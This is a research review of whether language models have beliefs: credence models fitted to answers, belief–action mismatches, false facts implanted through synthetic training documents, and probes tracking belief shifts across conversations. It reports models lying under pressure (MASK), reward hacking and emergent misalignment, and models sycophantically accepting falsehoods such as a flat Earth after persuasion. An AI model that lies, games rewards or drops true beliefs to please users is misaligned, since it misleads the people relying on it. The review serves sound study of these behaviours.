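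Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). This is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.4 for 0.6 and about −2.2 for 0.1. The number *a* measures how much a prompt favours yes regardless of the case, and *b* measures how strongly the answers depend on *z*. Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, but these stay the same for all the patients, so only *z* can explain why a model would screen one patient and not another. The formula also requires *b* to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes yes more likely. When a prompt asks for a probability, the answers should scatter around *z* itself, which is why *z* can count as a credence and not just as an arbitrary score.

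They estimated *a* and *b* from some of the cases. For each remaining case, they worked out *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict its other answers. They measured success mainly by concordance, which is the chance that the predictions correctly order two cases to which the model responded differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The strongest models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variance in their answers. The weaker models scored much lower. The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, so the study includes much newer models than most research on rewording.

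Allowing two hidden numbers per case hardly changed the predictions. That counts against fragmentation, at least for these problems, because if a model drew on different information when betting than when estimating probabilities, predicting its answers should have required a second number. But every prompt included the full description of the patient, game or experiment, and fragmentation is more likely to matter when a model has to recall something from training.

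The predictions also worked for unfamiliar questions, which is more impressive than a good fit because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. In one test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a threshold and predicted decisions in the third. In another, they fitted it to two of the three kinds of problem and predicted decisions in the third, for example using decisions about patients and Werewolf games to predict decisions about experiments. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models, even when both the presentation and the kind of problem were new, but got considerably worse for weaker models.

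Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's stated probability predicts its own decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together. Wu and colleagues found that self-reported confidence was close to useless for predicting whether answers were correct. Both findings can hold because a model can act consistently on a mistaken belief.

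The wording of a decision affected weaker models more than stronger ones. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

### How reasoning changes the hidden number

The credence can change while the model reasons. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases of each kind, without asking them to give a probability. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. If the reasoning had no influence, probabilities given after the same piece of reasoning would be no more alike than those given after different pieces.

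About half of the variation within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. The model's answers helped predict its decisions even when the two followed different reasoning, but they generally predicted better when both followed the same reasoning. So when the model gives opposite answers in two sessions, it may have reported the same degree of belief differently, or its reasoning may have led it to two different degrees of belief.

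### One credence, opposite answers

Suppose a model's credence that a conference exists is 0.6, and *b* = 1. Since logit(0.6) is about 0.4, a wording with *a* = +1 gives a logit of 1.4, and the model answers yes 80% of the time. A wording with *a* = −1 gives a logit of −0.6, and the model answers yes 36% of the time. If a tester uses each wording once, the two answers contradict each other 59% of the time, although the model's credence hasn't changed.

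A contradiction about one conference therefore doesn't rule out a single degree of belief. The test is whether ranking many names by yes-rate gives the same order under different wordings. The table shows made-up yes-rates for two models and four names. Both models have the same rates under the first wording.

| Name | Credence of model 1 | First wording, both models | Second wording, model 1 | Second wording, model 2 |
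|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 13% | 2% | 36% |
| B | 0.3 | 54% | 14% | 2% |
| C | 0.6 | 80% | 36% | 77% |
| D | 0.9 | 96% | 77% | 14% |

With the second wording, both models say yes about 32% of the time on average. Model 1 ranks the names in all six pairs the same way under both wordings, as we would expect if it had one credence per name. Model 2 does so for only three of the six pairs, which is what chance would produce, so its answers to one wording don't help predict its answers to the other.

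PhantomBench's results show why the size of a gap isn't enough to tell whether one degree of belief predicts both answers. GPT-OSS 20B accepted 4.7% of invented entities when asked directly whether they existed, but gave a location for 80.4%. If it had the same credence in all of them and *b* = 1, raising *a* by about 4.4 for the location question would produce this gap. We would need to know whether the entities it was most willing to accept were also those it was most willing to locate, and the averages don't show that.

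Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted invented entities as real far more often than invented terms (29.3% versus 2.8%). If one credence also governed its explanations, we would expect it to explain more of the entities, but it explained slightly fewer (28.6% versus 35.0%). This suggests that the model may not use the same credence to answer questions about existence and meaning. These averages aren't decisive, because the credences might be more spread out in one group than in the other, and because a model can work out a technical term's meaning from its parts.

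Smolin and Wilder did not test existence questions. Their prompts gave the model evidence to weigh, whereas a model asked about Methods in Intelligent Human has only its training and the name. The hidden number for such questions might also measure familiarity, as a probe's readings can. It would then be higher for famous fictions such as Bikini Bottom than for a small workshop that exists.

### Stated beliefs that don't match actions

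Earlier research found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how likely events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's odds and asked it to bet. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives 40%, the model should bet on the event.

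In every test, the side a model bet on matched its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Most of the models could place sensible bets on a coin toss, so they generally understood the task. Learning the market's odds doesn't explain the mismatch either. A model that lowers its estimate from 60% towards the market's 40% should still bet on the event as long as its estimate is above 40%.

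The bets did agree with one another. When Pal and colleagues changed the models' goal to maximising either their winnings or the logarithm of their wealth, the directions of the bets had a correlation of about 85–90%. The models could have based their bets on some stable number, but it can't be the probability they stated.

Whether a model seems inconsistent can also depend on how researchers measure its belief. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded how often they backed down. A consistent model should back down less often when it is more confident. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B did nearly the opposite when they measured confidence from token probabilities, scoring −0.891 on a scale from −1 to 1. It scored +0.636 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling. This is a good reason to infer a credence from many answers, as Smolin and Wilder do, instead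 of treating one measurement as the belief.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that a stated probability must meet to explain a model's decisions. First, it must contain all the relevant information the model used. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only some of them, and those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest. Then the model used information that it left out of its stated probability. Second, the decisions must shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. Without this condition, a model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would pass, because it would meet the first condition as long as its decisions contained no extra information.

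These conditions don't require researchers to know the model's preferences. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions, using diagnostic problems from four areas of medicine. The models' decisions reflected information missing from their stated probabilities, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

The better results in 2026 may partly reflect better models, since Smolin and Wilder found the same trend within a single study. But the tasks also differed, and a model might behave consistently when estimating a patient's risk from a description or when betting against a market, but not both.

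Most tests of existence questions can't show a mismatch between belief and action. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that when a model answers a question, its stated belief is also the answer that researchers score. That study instead used a game with hidden information, and found that a model's stated belief and chosen action can disagree even at the moment it acts. To test for such a mismatch about whether a conference exists, researchers would need to add an action, such as putting the conference in a calendar.

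### Choices that follow a pattern the model can't report

A model's behaviour can also follow a pattern that its explanations leave out. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, to choose between two options that each had four ratings. The options might be two drugs rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. Each option was better on at least one rating. The models also said which rating had mattered most to their choice.

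From 400 such problems per subject, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each rating. These weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. But the model named the rating that contributed most, according to the weights, only 61% of the time. Random guessing would match 25% of the time, or more often if the model named only ratings that favoured its choice. The models' reports were still partly accurate. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named symmetry, and it almost never drove their choices.

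Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists of patterns in behaviour. The result suggests that when a model gives a user two opposite answers about a conference, asking it why it changed its answer is not a reliable way to settle the matter. The explanation may leave out what made the difference, even if the answers follow a regular pattern.

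### Facts that researchers implant

When a model describes an obscure conference, researchers don't know what it ought to believe. They can instead give a model a false belief and check whether it behaves like the model's other beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each false fact, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the fact everywhere.

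One of their false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens get. In such tasks, the trained models generally used their implanted facts though no one had mentioned them.

Telling a model in its instructions to believe a fact also worked for these tasks, so it also matters whether the belief survives a challenge. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the fact when challenged, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. Asking a trained model to reason for longer made little difference.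 A trained version of Qwen3-32B mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also applied ordinary truth probes to the models' internal states. The probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts these had replaced as false. But the probes gave the same results for facts that models had only been given as instructions, and those models often backed down when challenged. So passing this test doesn't guarantee a lasting belief.

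A stricter test trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, using a smaller Llama model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of the made-up events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods they caught, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the generated documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

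The least plausible facts were the hardest to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, rather than the square, used this rule to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the rule, it identified the rule as false.

Researchers produced this flip deliberately, and a single low credence could explain it. Even a weak belief may be enough for the model to use the rule in a physics problem, which doesn't invite doubt, but only a strong belief would survive a request to find mistakes. The least plausible facts also generally did worst in all three kinds of test (in use, under challenge and inside the model), which fits this account. But four broad groups of facts are far too few to test a ranking, and fragmentation would explain the gravity example just as well.

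Other research has found limits to implanted beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as helpful, hoping that it would then learn to reward hack without the wider misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour still occurred. A belief can therefore affect what a model says without affecting what it learns from later training.

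Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its instructions. They counted an answer as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, Qwen3-8B succeeded 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on ten thousand facts. When challenged, the model abandoned these beliefs more often than models abandoned beliefs implanted one at a time. Further training to stop the model from mentioning the tag raised the success rate, but they warn that it also made the measure less trustworthy, because the model had now been trained for the test.

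They also tested existence directly by giving each model text such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measuring how likely it was to continue with "real". The test covered 24 real things and 24 that don't exist, including well-known fictions and invented names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on a single false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from nonexistent ones, even though that fact was unrelated to the names tested. The model trained on many facts kept most of that ability.

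*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar measure on 146 real, fictional and made-up things. Before the main test, the researchers discarded five others that the original model misjudged or could not clearly classify. Four were made up, which fits the difficulty models have with unfamiliar names.

Narrow training can also make a model less consistent about plainer matters. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. They avoided ambiguous questions and ones where a model might have no preference, since even a consistent model can answer those differently each time. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position all 20 times on 71–94% of the questions. But a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure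 code gave five incompatible identities when asked to describe itself. In some models, mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency. When an implanted belief comes and goes, the inconsistency may therefore be partly a side effect of the training, and not typical of beliefs that a model acquired normally.

### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, but nobody could sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained in 1942 that people who assert something imply that they believe it. Someone who asserted this sentence would therefore deny in the second half what they had implied in the first.

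In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models understand this connection between assertion and belief. Most of the models judged such sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than outright contradictions, as people do. They also accepted the sentences more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not asserting it. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't.

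The researchers then tested whether these judgements came from thinking about what a speaker would say. They described Robin, who has evidence that something is true but believes it is false. When the models chose what Robin could say, they had her assert only what she believed. But when given the paradoxical sentence and asked who might have said it, they included Robin, although they had not let her say it. Such mismatches became more frequent when the models reasoned first. They often named the paradox in their written reasoning and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

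The study concerns an imaginary speaker, so it doesn't show whether models follow this requirement in their own assertions. But it shows that a model can recognise "The conference exists, but I don't believe it does" as absurd without connecting what it asserts to what it believes. A model that passes a test of Moore's paradox could still deny in one session that a conference exists and then describe it in another.

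### When a wrong answer counts as a lie

A model also needs a belief about something in order to lie about it. On a standard definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to accept as true. If a model has no belief about a conference, its made-up description of the conference is false but not a lie.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, apply this definition to about 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They compare what the model says under this pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. They ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief, even if they are false. If the model contradicts itself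 or lacks the information, they record "no belief" and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

This rule prevents unstable answers from counting as dishonesty, but it is strict. If five answers were independent draws, a model with a yes-rate of 0.9 would give the same answer all five times only 59% of the time, and MASK would record no belief in the other 41% of cases. A model with a yes-rate of 0.5 would pass about 6% of the time.

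The rule can also give weak models high honesty scores. MASK's score is the percentage of situations in which a model doesn't lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of them, so it scores 87, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and scores 73. But Claude was explicitly honest in 47.6% of situations and the small model in 13.9%. In most situations, the small model neither lied nor was explicitly honest, because it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

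Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. They also tended to lie more, and this trend weakened but remained when Ren and colleagues left out the situations in which a model had no belief. So the trend isn't only due to larger models having more beliefs to contradict. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with MASK's classifications 83.6% of the time.

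*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more critical of MASK. When a second model read the whole conversation and judged whether the first had lied, its verdicts often differed from MASK's, and the researchers frequently agreed with the second model. They consider this less of a problem for comparing models overall than for deciding whether a particular answer was a lie. The models in the original MASK study are also old by now, but *Lies We Can See* (2026) repeated the test on 12 newer ones, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty.

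Suppose an organiser asks a model to write an advertisement for Methods in Intelligent Human, and the model describes an established conference. If the model denied that the conference exists in all five neutral answers, MASK would count the advertisement as a lie. If it denied this in three answers and affirmed it in two, MASK would record no belief and no lie. The advertisement would mislead readers equally in both cases, but developers would need to get the first model to stick to its neutral answers under pressure and the second to say that it doesn't know.

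## Whether the belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

MASK tests whether a model's neutral answers agree, which makes sense only if they all come from one believer. Some philosophers reject that assumption and hold that each conversation has its own believer. When a model denies in one conversation that Methods in Intelligent Human exists and describes it in another, they would see this as a disagreement between two believers, one of whom is wrong, rather than as one believer contradicting itself.

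### One believer per conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that chatbot users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls the chain of processing behind it a thread. Each step in a thread receives the conversation so far from the step before it, according to the definition quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025).

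Chalmers reaches this view by ruling out the alternatives, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out. The model itself is an abstract formula that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent set of beliefs. A particular computer doesn't fit either, because it handles many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California. Another candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever the hardware. But a service can switch models partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Unlike these candidates, the thread continues through changes of both server and model.

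*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* argues that something can be real even if it is spread over many machines. Its example is an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world. Customers can still put things in the cart and find them there later.

Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether models really believe anything by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists think this is all belief is, but Chalmers leaves that open. As Congdon quotes him, quasi-beliefs are "cheap": a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the size of the apartment. Congdon complains that a notion so easy to satisfy can't explain what distinguishes a language model from the vacuum cleaner. The notion is still useful for thinking about changed answers, because we can ask which quasi-beliefs a session has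 without first settling what a belief is.

Simon Goldstein thinks that these states are real beliefs. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, he says that beliefs exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology. He and Harvey Lederman think that the best theory of behaviour will treat each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs for the whole model. This view is attractive in the running example because, if we give each session its own belief, we can predict that the session that listed the topics will also supply a founding year. If we instead said that the model believes both that the conference exists and that it doesn't, we could predict nothing about its next answer.

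Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, attribute beliefs to the character that the user seems to be talking to. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers this character an illusion because every step of a conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre. They think the character emerges between user and model as each tries to predict the other, and that Birch is wrong to look for it inside the model.

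Keeling and Street call such characters "real patterns", a term from Daniel Dennett. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid, a shape called a glider travels across the screen although the cells only switch on and off. Predicting the grid efficiently requires mentioning gliders, and Keeling and Street argue that predicting a chat requires mentioning what the character believes. The same isn't true of Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*. It also isn't true of the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. Keeling and Street defend this only as a plausible view, and it depends on Dennett's theory of what mental states are.

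On this account, a user who asks what the conference Methods in Intelligent Human covers helps create a character who has heard of it. This is like going along with a speaker's assumption, except that the character would really believe the conference exists, even if nothing else did.

### What the sessions have in common

All the sessions run on the same weights, which is the main difficulty for the idea that they are separate believers. If 1,000 sessions all produce the answer that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, they agree because training put that information into the weights. Disagreement needs a shared explanation too. If 30% of sessions produce the answer that a conference exists, and another 1,000 sessions produce 30% again, that stable rate is a fact about the model and the question, not about any single session.

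Someone who counts each conversation as a separate believer can accept all this. People who went to the same school share many beliefs, and we don't conclude that the school holds them. Unlike schoolmates, though, two sessions with exactly the same text can't differ in belief until the software draws the first word of the answer. If it draws "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, the sessions may behave differently from then on. But their difference in belief then comes from their answers, whereas we usually explain what people say by what they already believed.

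In the branching experiment on reasoning, a model's answers helped predict its decisions even when the reasoning differed. This also suggests that sessions have more in common than they would need to if each were a separate believer.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a view on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a particular character, wherever that character appears. Such a mind can span many conversations, because they share the same weights, but it is not the whole model. Suppose a user grows attached to a chatbot character called Aura, loses the account, and gets the same model to produce Aura again. It is natural to think that the user has got Aura back, at least to some extent.

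This view makes the contradictions a problem again, because the same character can assert something in one session and deny it in another. Beckmann and Butlin consider two users who tell Aura incompatible things about a recent event. They don't find this much stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs in both cases. That defence works for their example but not for most of the contradictory answers about Methods in Intelligent Human, where users gave the model no information about the conference in either session. The sessions differed only in the wording of the question and the random sampling of the answer.

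### When the answer changes within a conversation

Counting one believer per conversation doesn't help when the model gives both answers in a single conversation, as GPT-5 did about the seahorse emoji. Congdon raises a similar problem. If a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, although the thread continues. Congdon doubts that something so easy to reverse is a psychological state, and suggests that if threads exist, they may be as short as a single token.

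One response is that the believer changed its mind. But people normally change their minds for a reason, and a request to play a villain is no reason to think anything is false. Another response is that a new believer took over. Beckmann and Butlin take this seriously for large changes of character, which they compare with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people think Gage survived as the same person. He kept his memories, and a chatbot's new character likewise has access to everything earlier in the conversation. This counts against treating the new character as a separate mind.

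That access involves more than rereading the text. A model stores some of its activations for every earlier token and uses them when it writes the next one. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the chatbot gradually comes to describe itself as conscious, then asked ten times who it was. Each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored activations for the chatbot's own earlier words towards those of an ordinary assistant, leaving the text unchanged, and it called itself a language model all ten times. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model, but it suggests that stored activations, which separate sessions don't share, help a character persist through a conversation.

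If we explained every changed answer by saying that a new believer had given it, no believer would ever contradict itself, and the theory would fit any set of answers. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by requiring that the beliefs we attribute predict behaviour without dividing the system too finely. A new believer is therefore a good explanation only when many answers change together.

### How much a conversation can change

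Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how closely a model's answers and activations change together. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions about general facts and about the topics of particular conversations. After each question they added "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe on the general-fact questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

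To summarise the readings, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one and added up the differences:

margin = Σ [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)]

If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question adds 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe classifies the wrong answer as factual.

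Telling Gemma that it was "opposite day", with two examples, was enough to reverse the readings of a simple probe. The probe may have been detecting the expected answer rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also trained later probes on opposite-day questions, so that the probes would identify the factual answer whether or not it was opposite day. The researchers then inserted two prewritten conversations before the questions, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

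The improved probe's readings reversed too, but only for questions about the topic of the conversation. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
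| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The result for chakras is clearer than the result for consciousness, because people disagree about what a model should say about its own consciousness. After the conversation, Gemma got none of the questions about chakras right but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so the conversation didn't simply make it worse at answering questions in general.

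The readings also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker change, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Another model, Qwen3 14B, was so unreliable on the consciousness questions from the start that the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test on it.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its beliefs hadn't changed. When they gave it a script in which two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories, which were openly made up, had much less effect. When the chatbot in the chakras conversation criticised its own earlier replies, the readings moved partway back.

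The debate script makes a lasting change of mind unlikely. Ruling out that each character had its own belief, as Keeling and Street might claim, is harder, because that would also make the readings switch with the speaker. The main readings also can't show whether these representations produced the answers, because the researchers took them after the answer was already in the text. In a separate experiment, they steered activations before the answer, in a direction that normally made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, steering in the same direction made it more likely to say no.

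A probe that works in new sessions may give the opposite reading later in a conversation. A researcher who wants to use the probe to find one belief behind all of a model's answers would then need some other way to tell whether the belief had changed or the reading now meant something different.

### After a model accepts a false correction

Another way to find out what a conversation has changed is to copy it and continue each copy differently. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, did this with factual questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two wordings. A simulated user contradicted the right answer, asserted a false one, insisted on it, and finally appealed to authority. When the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation, edited the history differently in each copy, and asked the question again.

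For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, they compared four histories for 46 of these cases. The final question was the same each time:

| What came before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

Llama could therefore still produce the right answer in most cases, but something in the conversation was preventing it. A new session was certain to be free of the false correction, because a conversation doesn't change the weights. The difference between 16 and 42 is more informative, because it measures how strongly the conversation history affects what Llama reports.

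The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in the same way showed no difference that was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. History may still have affected them. In the main experiment, Qwen 3.5 4B answered correctly 93% of the time even with the full conversation in view, which left little room for improvement. All of these models were small and compressed, and the results depended on details of the set-up. An earlier run of the full-history test on Llama produced 7 correct answers instead of 16.

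A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer to 62 of 67 questions, then gave the right answer to all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. If the belief belonged to the conversation, it changed twice in quick succession without new evidence. It seems more likely that the model went along with the user for a turn without believing the false answer. Llama 3.2 3B gave in about as often in this experiment but returned to the right answer in only 24 of 300 cases. But not all of Llama's failures were continued agreement with the user. In an earlier set of 126 full-history answers from five models, only 20 repeated the falsehood, while 36 hedged or declined to answer.

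Treating the answer in a new session as what the model really believes can discard correct information from the user. Dutta and colleagues tested a version of this approach on Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever an answer changed, they asked again in two new sessions and kept the result only if both agreed. This reduced lasting errors from 2 in 200 to none, but when the user's correction had been right, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none. A new session without search would likewise discard what the user had told the model about a recent event, such as the approval of the lighthouse emoji.

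### Beliefs under argument

Models may be easy to argue out of obscure facts but hold more basic beliefs firmly across conversations. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to argue 16 models out of each of five well-established claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Eight of the models were from October 2025 and eight from February 2026, and they included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

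None of the 20 challenges offered evidence against the claims themselves. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model has only its training data and so can't really know anything. Every model first rejected the false claim and later accepted it on at least one path through the challenges. After one appeal to trust, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and went on to explain why ships disappear over the horizon. Newer models were better at resisting emotional appeals, but arguments about whether they could know anything still worked on them.

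"Gave way" here includes openly suspending judgement, which doesn't contradict the earlier answer. The researchers also ran each dialogue five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if it happened in any of the five runs. That makes 100 answers for each model and claim. A model that gave way in a random 1% of its answers would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Answers within a dialogue aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but the test can't distinguish an occasional lapse from a habit.

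Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims don't work as core beliefs, which a believer should keep even when they can't answer the argument against them. They did not test people, some of whom might also say odd things after 20 rounds of argument. They also can't rule out that a model was going along with the user without saying so. Their results fit the pattern in the other two studies, in which new conversations start with much the same answers and long ones can end with different ones.

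### Changing the character on purpose

If beliefs belong to characters, then giving a model a new character should change more than its words. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. The researchers used truth probes to compare falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

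Instructions alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but the probe's readings changed much less. False statements that the character would have believed scored as less false than other falsehoods, though still not as true.

The researchers also changed the model's weights in three ways and measured the effect on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training on 300 answers in character raised the readings by 0.05, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, training the model on a written account of the character's outlook, raised the readings by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change in readings came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in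 general. Readings for falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended the false claims it was tested on 56% of the time.

Instructions to play Darwin had little effect on Llama's readings, while a conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's. This may be because the models differ, or because the researchers took their readings in different places. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read statements in the user's part of the conversation, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. The place could matter because Beckmann and Butlin found signs in Qwen 3 32B that a character is active only while the model is writing. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's part, so the place probably isn't the whole explanation. The content of the conversation may matter more. Llama received a description of who it was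 supposed to be, whereas Gemma's history contained several replies in which it had apparently already made the strange claims.

### What each candidate predicts

The table compares the candidates, with characters in two rows because they could exist in one conversation or in many.

| Who has the belief | New sessions | Long conversations | Changed characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One belief throughout; chance and wording explain different answers | Answers may drift, but the internal verdict stays the same | The words change and the verdict doesn't |
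| The conversation | Beliefs can differ, though shared training makes many of them agree | One believer can change its mind, and the change affects later answers | The same believer pretends or changes its mind |
| A character in one conversation | Beliefs can differ, even between similar characters | Beliefs last as long as the character does | A new believer arrives with new beliefs |
| A character in many conversations | The same character brings the same beliefs, apart from what users have told it | Beliefs last as long as the character does | Old beliefs return whenever the character does |

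Evidence from new sessions mostly supports the view that the belief belongs to the model. The models tested by Sokol and colleagues all started by rejecting the false claims, and Llama 3.2 3B recovered 41 of its 46 answers as soon as the conversation history was removed. The sessions' shared weights explain these results, and treating each session as a separate believer adds little to that explanation.

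Long conversations suggest, at least for Gemma, that the belief belongs to a character or to the conversation rather than to the model. Gemma's internal readings reversed along with its answers, which doesn't fit a fixed belief held by the model. In the scripted debate, the readings switched with each speaker, which fits separate beliefs for each character better than a single belief for the whole conversation. The DeepSeek model returned immediately to the right answer, which best fits a belief held by the model. Instructions to play Darwin left the readings mostly in place, as expected if the belief belongs to the model, but changing the character through deeper training moved them. That training also altered the weights, so it can't show whether the belief belongs to the character or to what is now a slightly different model.

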